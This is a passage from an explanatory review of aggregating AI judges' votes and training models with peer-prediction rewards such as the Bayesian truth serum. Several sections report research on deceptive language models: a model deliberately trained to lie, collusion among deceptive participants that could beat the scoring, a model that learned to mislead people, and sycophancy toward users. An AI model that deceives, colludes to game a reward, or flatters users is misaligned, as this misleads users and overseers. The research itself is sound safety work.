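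The ordinary rule's failure on HLE is more informative because the majority was wrong on about four fifths of the questions, which left the rule plenty of errors to correct. If some samples had given the correct answer and predicted that most others would not, the rule should have corrected many of those errors, but its accuracy was the same as the majority's.

### Agreement on random strings

Models may give the same answers because they learned the same facts and falsehoods. To find out whether anything else makes them agree, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts with no correct answer. Each contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. For two models that use the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 means choosing the same letter 51% of the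 time instead of 25%. The pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

Kappa already corrects for chance agreement, so a shared tendency to choose "A" does not explain the result. The models must respond to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appears in them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from shared biases built into the models, not from shared knowledge.

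The control rules out shared factual knowledge as the only source of correlation, but it doesn't rule out shared training data, since models could learn the same habits for answering multiple-choice questions from the same texts. It also can't show how much these habits contribute to errors on real questions, where a model can use factual knowledge.

### Inferring predictions from past answers

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) infers meta-predictions instead of asking models for them. Several models answer many questions, and the organiser counts how often each pair agrees. If models A and B agree on 80% of two-option questions, the organiser treats a "yes" from A as a prediction that B will say "yes" with 80% probability. The organiser needs no answer key, but must shuffle the order of the options so that a shared preference for one position does not look like agreement.

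Ai and colleagues prove that, with these inferred predictions, the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than a majority vote does. The reason is easiest to see with two options, where the rule weights each model's vote in proportion to how often that model disagrees with the others.

In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. An accurate model agrees with the other accurate one every time and with each guesser half the time, which averages 67%. A guesser agrees with each of the other models half the time. Because the accurate models' agreement is predictable, the rule gives each of them a weight of only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for each guesser. When both guessers pick the wrong answer, they outvote the accurate models. The rule is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties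 at random.

Ai and colleagues propose an alternative, inverse surprising popularity, which uses the prediction that each model's vote would have implied if the model had chosen a different answer. With two options, this method weights each model by how often it agrees with the others. The accurate models now get a weight of 0.67 each and the guessers 0.5, so the correct answer always wins.

Their other method, optimal weights, starts from each model's accuracy. On questions with K options, a model that is right with probability x gets the weight

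ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x))

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better model can outvote five of the weaker ones. No rule can do better if the models' errors are independent. If all the models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the best rule is a majority vote.

An organiser without gold items has to estimate the models' accuracies. One version of the method uses the inverse rule's verdicts as a provisional answer key. Another calculates the accuracies from how often the models agree. Two models with accuracies x and y and independent errors agree on two-option questions with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). If three such models agree in pairs on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and all are better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

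Shared errors can ruin this calculation. Suppose the models with accuracies of 80% and 70% share a misconception and so agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%. The same equations now estimate the three accuracies as 75%, 97% and 82%, which makes the best model look like the worst. The model rated at 97% gets enough weight to outvote the other two, so the panel is right 80% of the time. A simple majority vote would have been right 83% of the time, and the best model alone 90%.

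The theory excludes such cases. Ai and colleagues assume that each model does at least as well as random guessing and that, given the true answer, the models' errors are independent. An extension allows some questions to be harder than others, but no model does worse than chance even on the hardest, so there are no trap questions of the kind the surprisingly popular rule was designed for. A model's inferred prediction also depends only on its answer and its general record of agreement, so it cannot reflect knowledge of why most of the others will get a particular question wrong. The proof therefore does not show that majority voting beats the original rule when there is an informed minority.

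In their main experiment, Ai and colleagues combined the answers of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The models chose the better of two AI answers (UltraFeedback), answered multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and predicted which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers (ARMMAN). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated optimal weights | Best single model |
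|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The gains over a majority vote are statistically significant but small. They were larger, up to 14 points, in some of the 16 panels that Ai and colleagues built from stronger and weaker models. The UltraFeedback result warrants some caution because the dataset's preference labels came from GPT-4, a close relative of one of the raters, so any bias the two models share counts as accuracy.

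The most relevant test for shared misconceptions used 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote was right on 17% of these, the inverse rule on 19% and even the optimal weights on only 25%. The majority vote could be right only when the other two models both chose the correct answer and the tie was broken in their favour. The weights probably helped mainly by breaking such ties in favour of the stronger models.

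### The truth serum on code reviews

*Machine Truth Serum* (2019) adapted the Bayesian truth serum to machine classifiers. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, ICML 2026) tested the serum on language models. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and Liu scored their answers with several variants of the serum and with the surprisingly popular rule. Each of these methods was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

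The surprisingly popular rule seems to have overturned eight correct majorities without correcting any wrong ones. An exact test gives the reported p-value of 0.0078 when there are eight disagreements and all go the same way. Eight items are also 0.9% of 871, which fits the reported gap. In the human trivia study, the rule also changed few verdicts, but those changes were for the better.

The serum did improve calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Every variant reduced the average mismatch by 21 to 32% compared with a majority vote. Liu attributes this to the scores pulling the panel's confidence towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence but sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. An organiser could keep the majority's verdicts and use the serum only to estimate how likely they are to be right, although gold items measure this more directly.

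### Fifteen models on prediction-market questions

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but did not ask them for meta-predictions. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 254 yes/no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. The main comparison used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

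Douven scored the forecasts by their average squared error, where lower is better and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The simple average of the 15 models scored 0.313. A logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model, but only the regression beat a constant 50%.

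Much of this improvement may come from making the forecasts less extreme. A formula that used only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku's probabilities scored 0.243, and its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%. But the learned weights did contain some information, since the regression's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 57% of the questions, compared with 51% for the simple average. The regression gave larger weights to models whose errors overlapped less with the others' errors. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those models lowered the panel's forecast.

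Testing AI raters on older questions can mislead. Across the original 208 questions, the average error of the five small models was 36% higher than that of the ten commercial ones. On the 94 new questions, the gap was 9%, probably because the commercial models had learned many of the earlier outcomes in training. Human traders were much more accurate than the models. On the 208 questions, market prices from the latest date that any model's training data ended scored 0.132, against 0.266 for the models' average.

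### Why the rules fail on AI panels

The simplest explanation is that AI panels seldom contain an informed minority. Samples from one model all draw on the same knowledge, so a sample that differs from the rest usually does so by chance. Different models could in principle have different knowledge, but the HLE results show little sign of it. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) offers a possible reason. It tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found a tendency to choose popular options over less popular correct ones. Models with this tendency are likely to join the majority when it is wrong, instead of forming an informed minority.

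Liu blames shared training data, which breaks the assumption that raters receive independent clues. But correlated errors alone do not make the surprisingly popular rule fail. Most people in the Philadelphia example hold the same misconception, and the rule works because the rest know the correct answer. Shared data does the most harm when it leaves every model without the fact that would correct the error, so this explanation partly accounts for the previous one.

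Weak meta-predictions are a less likely cause, at least the kind that hurt results in the human trivia study, where most average predictions were close to 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted vote shares well, much better than their confidence predicted whether they were right. Yet accurate predictions can also make the rule useless. If models on both sides predict that 80% will say "yes", and 80% do, there is no difference between the predicted and actual votes for the rule to use. People who thought Philadelphia was the capital overestimated how many others agreed because their belief and their prediction came from the same clue. A model may have read separately how common a misconception is, in which case we can learn little from its prediction about which answer it has evidence for.

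No published experiment separates these explanations. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for answers and predictions in separate prompts, so we can't tell from their data whether the samples that answered correctly also predicted that they would be in the minority. A better test would create an informed minority, for example by giving a third of the panel the correct fact. The researcher would then ask each model for its answer and prediction together and check whether the rule selects the correct answer. If it still failed, the predictions would be at fault.

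### How far the results reach

None of these tests included the leading models of late 2026, so their accuracy figures will not carry over to today's systems. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used open models from 2025 or earlier, and Ai and colleagues used even older ones. Douven tested models as recent as early 2026 but did not collect meta-predictions.

The case against the surprisingly popular rule probably still holds for stronger models on ordinary questions. As models improve, the majority is wrong less often, so the rule has fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts it could overturn. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. However, stronger models may be better at recognising a popular mistake and expecting others to make it, though it is unknown whether they do this often enough to help on trap questions.

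Newer work suggests that AI judges still share errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (August 2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users. Judges using different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real results. A panel of 16 votes was worth only about two independent ones, and drawing eight votes from each of two models worked no better than drawing all 16 from one.

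### What to try instead

An organiser with gold items should first check whether the panel beats its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single model was right on 95.5% of RewardBench items and the panel on 92.7%. On two sets of reasoning questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The researcher picked the best model using the same items, which slightly inflates its lead, but not enough to explain gaps this large when each dataset has 1,000 items. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate on the main dataset.

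If the organiser still wants a panel, they can also use the gold items to weight the judges. The gain may be small, since weighting the nine judges by measured accuracy beat a majority vote by at most 0.2 points. If there are many labels, the organiser could instead train a single judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared eight untrained AI judges with one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. The trained model matched people's choices significantly more often than the eight judges' majority vote, which matched them only about half the time on a three-way choice. But a judge trained this way also learns any misconception that the people share.

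For an organiser who has no gold items, the most promising method is to model how the judges' votes depend on one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) criticises Ai and colleagues for assuming that judges' errors are independent. Its method estimates how often each judge tends to say "yes" and how strongly each pair tends to vote alike, separately for items whose true answer is "yes" and items whose true answer is "no". It then works out which answer better explains the whole pattern of votes. If two judges nearly always vote alike, the second vote adds little evidence, while an unusual pattern of agreement can be a clue to the true answer.

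With six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, this method raised accuracy from a majority vote's 80% to 90% at judging whether a passage answered a question, from 69% to 79% at detecting toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% at spotting false summaries. These gains are much larger than those of Ai and colleagues, but the main comparison was with voting rules and left out the best single judge. The method also has many parameters to estimate, and the researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

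In *Nine Judges*, two more complicated rules did not consistently beat a majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone and assumes independent errors, was 1.3 points worse than a majority vote on one dataset and 0.8 points better on another. A rule that reduced the weight of correlated judges did well on RewardBench but worse than a majority vote elsewhere. None of these methods can correct an error that every judge makes. Even a few hundred gold items would help the organiser notice if a more complicated rule was making the results worse.

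*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) uses a rule based on delegating votes to combine repeated samples of one model, without needing labels. It reports a gain of 1.5 points over majority voting on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark.

Meta-predictions may still help the organiser decide what to check. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted consensus to flag risky questions, which the organiser can then send to a search tool or a person. The organiser should include some unanimous verdicts as well as disputed ones, since the panel won't disagree about a misconception that all its members share.

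## Training a model on peer-prediction scores

With little change, a peer-prediction payment scheme can supply the training rewards that come from a reward model in ordinary training on human feedback. The models take the place of the raters, and their answers take the place of the raters' reports. Several models, or several samples of one model, answer the same question, and a formula scores each answer by its relation to the others, so nobody has to judge the answers or know the correct one.

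People may not work out what a payment rewards, as seems to have happened in one version of the sweets game, but training pushes a model towards higher scores whether or not it understands what they reward. However, a truthful equilibrium means only that no participant gains by lying alone. Copies of one model change together during training, so the scores they could get by all changing their answers at once also matter.

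### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction both to compare models and to train them. Each round has three roles. The source is the participant that receives the score, the target is another participant, and the expert is a separate model that may be much weaker than either. The procedure has four steps:

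1. All participants answer the question and give their reasoning.
2. The expert reads the question, along with the target's answers to three earlier questions. The software calculates the probability that the expert would write the target's new answer word for word.
3. The software repeats the calculation after also showing the expert the source's answers to all four questions.
4. The source earns the difference between the two log-probabilities:

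log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. If the answer instead lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's scores add up. The reasoning makes up most of the text, so it affects the score much more than the final answer does.

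The developer pairs the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one, then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. This makes the model more likely to write the first answer and less likely to write the second.

The idea is that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the reverse. In a talk about the paper, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the rolling circle puzzle. They ask the audience to solve it, then to guess what a random person in the room would most likely answer.

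The formula does not quite match this idea. If the expert's probabilities are consistent, A's answer helps predict B's exactly as much as B's helps predict A's, because both scores equal log[P(A and B)/(P(A) × P(B))], so two participants scored against each other would always tie. If the score separates an honest participant from a deceptive one in a pool of two, the difference must come from something outside the theory, such as the expert's imperfect predictions.

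### What the theorems guarantee

The first of Qiu and colleagues' two theorems assumes a common prior, which here means that participants agree on how likely each combination of answers is. It shows that honest answers then form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof relies on the fact that when everyone is honest, a source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Altering an answer can never increase this mutual information. A reversible alteration leaves it unchanged, so participants who all swapped "true" and "false" would score as high as honest ones.

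The second theorem lets participants and experts start from different beliefs, as long as all these beliefs come from the same population. Honesty is then close to an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + k/δ)

Here I limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, L limits how much beliefs can differ, and k is the number of possible answers. ε is the most a liar could gain, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L both at 1, four possible answers, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the guarantee doesn't cover its results.

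In both theorems, an honest participant is one that reports its "personal answer". The correct answer appears in neither proof.

### Recovering a model trained to deceive

To test the reward, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 preference pairs made from peer-prediction scores. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine.

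The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on the ratings of an AI judge, with either SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B as the judge. But three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model, so the pairs mostly taught the damaged model to prefer answers that an undamaged copy would give. The same training had little effect on Llama models that had not learned to deceive.

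### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 0.135 to 7 billion. Peer prediction worked better as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

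Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the informant, so an honest one helps more and a lying one does more harm.

In a further test, two copies of one model answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively. The expert SmolLM-360M gave the honest copy a higher score on 54% of questions when the participants were also SmolLM-360M, and on 79% when they were the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. Size was not the only factor, because Qwen2.5-7B as the expert scored the honest copy higher on 81% of questions when the participants were about a fifth of its size. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert and Qwen2.5-7B as the participants, the figure was only 44%.

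Detecting a lie is easier than detecting a mistake. The next table shows how strongly three kinds of score correlated with whether answers were correct. The consistency score rewards answers that agree with others.

| Size of expert or judge (billion parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
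| AI judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best with small experts, but the largest judge gave the best result overall. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a yes/no outcome are always low. That explains only part of why the correlations were weak, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated right answers from an equal number of wrong ones would have a correlation of 0.8.

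They advise developers to try several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keep the best expert. The results vary so much that this step is essential, so the method still needs some tasks with known answers even though the score does not use them.

The extra compute is modest. Scoring about 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 GPU-hours, compared with 10 to 30 for an AI judge.

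### When most participants deceive

If most participants are honest, a score could detect deception just by measuring how similar each answer is to the rest. To address this objection, Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment with six participants from three model families, half honest and half deceptive. The scores still identified the deceptive answers, and small experts again did best.

Another test had less favourable results. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored above them. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the participants lied, but the results were mixed when three of the four did. Even then, a participant usually raised its score by switching to honesty while the others' answers stayed the same.

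Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive without colluding. The experiments also leave out collusion, which is the worst case. Each deceptive participant was told to write a convincing false answer but did not coordinate it with the others. A group that always told the same lie would be easier to predict and would probably score higher.

Lies that a model is instructed to tell may also differ from those it learns to tell in training. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the model from Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, which had learned to mislead people when it was trained on human feedback. Small experts were again good at identifying its answers. This makes it less likely that the method works only on artificial lies, although that model is much weaker than current ones.

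### The truth serum inside one group of samples

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less likely to adopt a user's mistaken opinion. Their participants are 64 answers from one model to the same prompt. Training repeats these steps:

1. The prompt gives a true/false question and states the user's opinion.
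2. Each of the 64 samples gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true".
3. The truth serum scores each sample by whether its answer is more common in the group than the samples predicted, and by how close its own prediction is to the group's actual answers.
4. A training method called group relative policy optimisation compares each score with the group's average. It makes the model more likely to produce the samples that scored above average and less likely to produce the rest.

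Suppose the user believes a false statement, and 40 of 64 samples call it "true" while 24 call it "false". If every sample predicted that 80% would answer "true", then "false" is more common than predicted. Each "false" answer scores 0.55 and each "true" answer scores −0.33, so training favours the correct answer. If every sample had predicted 50%, "true" would have been more common than predicted, and training would have made the model more sycophantic.

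The reward therefore depends on accurate predictions, which the second part of the score encourages. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise while the predictions were still poor, and it rose temporarily in four of their five runs with versions of this reward. Their proof that honesty gets a higher reward than copying the user assumes accurate predictions and a very large group, and the result holds only on average over many questions.

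The main experiment used 800 questions to train SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 100 to test it. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% after. The model's accuracy with the opinion added rose from 80% to 93% after training.

The table compares this result with other rewards and with methods that train on correct answers. Changes are in percentage points.

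| Training method | Uses correct answers | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | No | −19 | +13 |
| Score for surprising answers only | No | +24 | −29 |
| Score for accurate predictions only | No | −14 | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | No | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | No | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed total payment | No | 0 | −5 |
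| Reward for correct answers | Yes | −18 | +17 |
| Examples with made-up user opinions | Yes | −23 | +22 |
| Pinpoint tuning, which changes only selected parts of the model | Yes | −21 | +19 |
| SMART, which searches for good reasoning | Yes | −6 | 0 |

When the researchers removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model eventually gave the same answer to almost everything. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full truth serum, even though the prediction score does not depend on which answer a sample gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may explain this, because it tells the model that surprisingly common answers will earn a reward. Another possible explanation is that samples in the majority also make better predictions. Until someone tests these explanations, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding surprising answers.

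The peer truth serum requires no predictions and gives a higher score for matching another sample on an answer that has been rare in the past. The robust Bayesian truth serum, which Witkowski and Parkes designed for small groups, has the strongest guarantee of honesty but did not help. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that giving higher scores for rarer answers matters more than having an honest equilibrium. They add that the robust version's scores are much noisier, which could explain its failure.

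The main result did not carry over well to other models. On the same true/false test, answer flips fell by 9 points for Phi-3 but rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. These increases could be due to chance, and some of the models had less sycophancy to remove. The researchers chose the Phi-3 version by hand, using the correct answers, because their automatic rule had selected one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. In conversations where the user objected repeatedly, all five models kept their position for longer, but the improvement was significant for only three.

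Training on examples with made-up opinions worked slightly better than the truth serum and took about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum takes so much computation because it needs 64 new answers for every question. A developer who can obtain correct answers to a few hundred questions should therefore try training on examples with made-up opinions first.

### Related methods

Selecting *surprisingly likely* answers requires neither training nor a group. In *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, Goel (2023) divides the probability a model assigns to an answer given the question by the probability it assigns to the same answer given only a question mark. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question. Goel tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead models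 to repeat popular misconceptions.

For LLaMA-2 7B, choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised accuracy from 34% to 58%. Much of that gain may have come from removing a bias towards short answers, because just adjusting the original probabilities for length gave 54%. The ratio raised accuracy from 33% to 73% on questions labelled misconceptions, but lowered it from 75% to 8% on those labelled misinformation. In categories where accuracy fell, many of the correct answers were "I have no comment", which is about equally likely after any question and so gets a low ratio.

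Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, adjust models' verdicts without changing the models themselves. Three models judge whether a fourth model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the organiser counts how often both approve, how often both reject, and how often only one or the other approves. The score is based on

both approve × both reject − only the first approves × only the second approves

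This quantity is zero for a judge that approves everything. The organiser calculates it separately for two halves of the questions and multiplies the results. Over ten rounds, the procedure shifts each judge towards verdicts that raise that judge's score.

The judges' majority was then right on 87% of a set of hard science questions, compared with 78% for the best alternative. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose only to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, because the models run separately. But Kim and colleagues found that separately run models often choose the same wrong answer, and the score rewards this agreement too.

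In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer served as a reference, and the other models trained on their own answers, with larger updates when an answer did little to predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. The cause of the gain is unclear, because this rule most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the reference worst.

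### Drawing out a belief or correcting it

A reward for honesty can correct a deceptive or sycophantic model, because that model's answers differ from what its own knowledge supports. The experiments give little sign that these rewards correct sincere mistakes, where the model's answer already matches its beliefs. In the main truth-serum experiment, accuracy under pressure from the user's opinion rose by 13 points, while accuracy without that opinion fell by two. Mytsyk and colleagues say that if a model's beliefs were wrong, the same reward would preserve the error.

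The method cannot correct a mistake that appears in every sample. If all 64 samples give the same false answer and predict it with certainty, each scores zero. No score is above or below average, so training does not change the model.

Peer prediction could in principle correct a mistake that most, but not all, participants make. In the Philadelphia example, an ideal expert in Qiu and colleagues' scheme would expect one sixth of answers to be "no" before seeing any. One "no" raises the expected share of other "no" answers to 2/7, so a "no" paired with another "no" scores ln(12/7), or 0.54. A "yes" paired with another "yes" scores only 0.03, because "yes" was already likely, and a mismatch scores −0.15. If two thirds of a large pool say "yes", the correct answer, "no", scores 0.08 on average, while "yes" scores −0.03.

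The training experiment's pool of four is too small for this advantage to be reliable. A single "no" among three "yes" answers gets the lowest score, while two or three "no" answers get the highest. If each participant says "no" with probability 1/3, the two cases are equally likely, so half the useful preference pairs favour the false answer. This is still better than rewarding agreement with the majority, which would favour "yes" four times as often as "no".

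The calculation also assumes that the expert knows how people would answer if Philadelphia were the capital and if it were not. A very small language model may not know this. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that the correlation varies because participants' starting beliefs differ less in science and mathematics. It may also vary because general knowledge contains more popular misconceptions, which would make false answers good predictors of one another.

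Using different models as participants helps only if some of them lack the misconception. When all of them hold it, each honest answer helps the expert predict the same false answer from the others. The score then rewards honesty, as the theorem guarantees, but training gives the models no incentive to change the belief.

Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Mytsyk and colleagues report separate results for questions that the original model got wrong without any pressure or instruction to deceive. A developer could measure this by collecting such questions from an independently checked set, training on the peer-prediction score without using the checked answers, and counting how many mistakes disappear. Counting correct answers that become wrong is also important, because the reward could make a misconception found in most of a model's samples appear in all of them.

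## Checking the raters against evidence from outside the pool

If every rater believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, then votes, meta-predictions and peer-prediction scores will all support the mistake, so somebody has to look up the answer. Checking usually takes a lot of time or money, so the organiser has to decide which verdicts to check and how many.

The most direct method is to compare a sample of verdicts with gold items or expert judgments. Two cheaper methods use ordinary raters, but with more care about which of their judgments to trust. One requires agreement between people who usually disagree. The other has two AI models debate a verdict until the dispute narrows to a question simple enough for a person to answer.

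### Choosing which verdicts to check

The best outside evidence, such as a program's test results, does not depend on anyone's judgment. Where judgment is unavoidable, experts can supply it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its errors. A rater can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and the marked errors make it possible to detect this. But such labels are slow and expensive to produce, and even experts often find the checking difficult.

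A published set shows only how raters do on that set. To learn how often they are wrong in their own work, the organiser needs a random sample of their actual verdicts, drawn after they have finished so that nobody can take extra care over the sampled items.

The sample must include unanimous verdicts, because raters do not dispute a misconception they all share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was unanimous and wrong on 29 of 1,000 items.

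Suppose a pool has produced 10,000 verdicts, of which 8,000 are unanimous and 2,000 are split. Experts check 100 of each kind and find two errors among the unanimous verdicts and 30 among the split ones. The best estimate is 160 errors among all the unanimous verdicts and 600 among all the split ones, or 7.6% of the total. Dividing the 32 errors by the 200 checks would give 16%, which is far too high because split verdicts make up half the sample but only a fifth of all verdicts.

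Any money left for corrections should go mainly to split verdicts, where each check finds 15 times as many errors as in unanimous ones. But if a check does find an error in a unanimous verdict, it is worth looking for similar errors, since a misconception rarely affects only one item.

### How many checks an audit needs

If a share p of verdicts is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 checks, this chance falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. So if an audit finds no errors in 100 random checks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. For any audit that finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately this limit. The table shows the limit for each result.

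| Errors found | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

These limits hold whether the pool has produced ten thousand verdicts or ten million. However, they apply to the average over all verdicts, and a misconception may affect only a few. If raters are always wrong about a drug that comes up in 1% of items, a sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of including none about that drug. The organiser should therefore draw separate samples from the topics where a mistake would do the most harm.

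### Spot checks as an incentive

Spot checks can also make raters take more care. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose paying a flat fee for most items and, on a random few, a reward for agreeing with a trusted evaluator. Raters do best by working carefully if the chance of a check is at least

cost of effort / (expected reward for careful work − expected reward for the best careless answer)

Suppose judging an item carefully takes effort worth 15 cents, and a rater earns $5 for agreeing with the expert on a checked item. Careful raters agree with the expert 80% of the time, and raters who just pick the longer answer agree 50% of the time. Being careful then raises the expected reward on a checked item by $1.50, so the organiser must check at least 10% of items to make the effort worthwhile. Doubling the reward halves this to 5%. The model assumes that raters care only about their average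 pay, but real people may dislike having so much depend on a few items.

Adding peer prediction on the unchecked items can increase the number of checks needed. Raters can earn peer-prediction payments by coordinating on a surface feature such as length, and the checks must then be frequent enough to draw them away from this. With a flat fee, coordination earns nothing, so a rater's best choice does not depend on what the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee never needs more checks than any of the combined schemes they examined. They had also found, in a three-year study, that it worked well for peer grading in a large class.

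Gold items can take the expert's place in such a scheme. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bonus for annotators who do well enough on hidden gold items. Its theory implies that these items should have very certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In experiments on Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, such items revealed annotators' behaviour better than conventional attention checks, which tell people which answer to give.

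But an item that catches careless raters can be useless for catching a misconception. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select their items, and its confidence may be highest where raters all make the same mistake. Raters who sincerely hold the misconception will also lose the bonus, and they won't learn why unless the organiser shows them the evidence.

### When the experts are wrong too

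Gao and colleagues assume that trusted evaluators make random errors but have no bias. If the evaluators share the raters' misconception, a bonus for agreeing with the evaluators will pay an informed minority of raters to hide what they know.

If the experts make the same mistake as the raters on half the items the raters get wrong, they will notice only half the errors. When an audit of 100 items finds no errors, the error rate could then be as high as 6% instead of 3%. If the experts share every mistake, the audit will find nothing however many items they check.

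The organiser can test for shared misconceptions by giving the experts some items whose answers come from a measurement or a later event. Hiring experts with different training also helps, as does asking them for the evidence behind each verdict. A second person can then go back to the original source, which may reveal that several experts relied on the same faulty textbook.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

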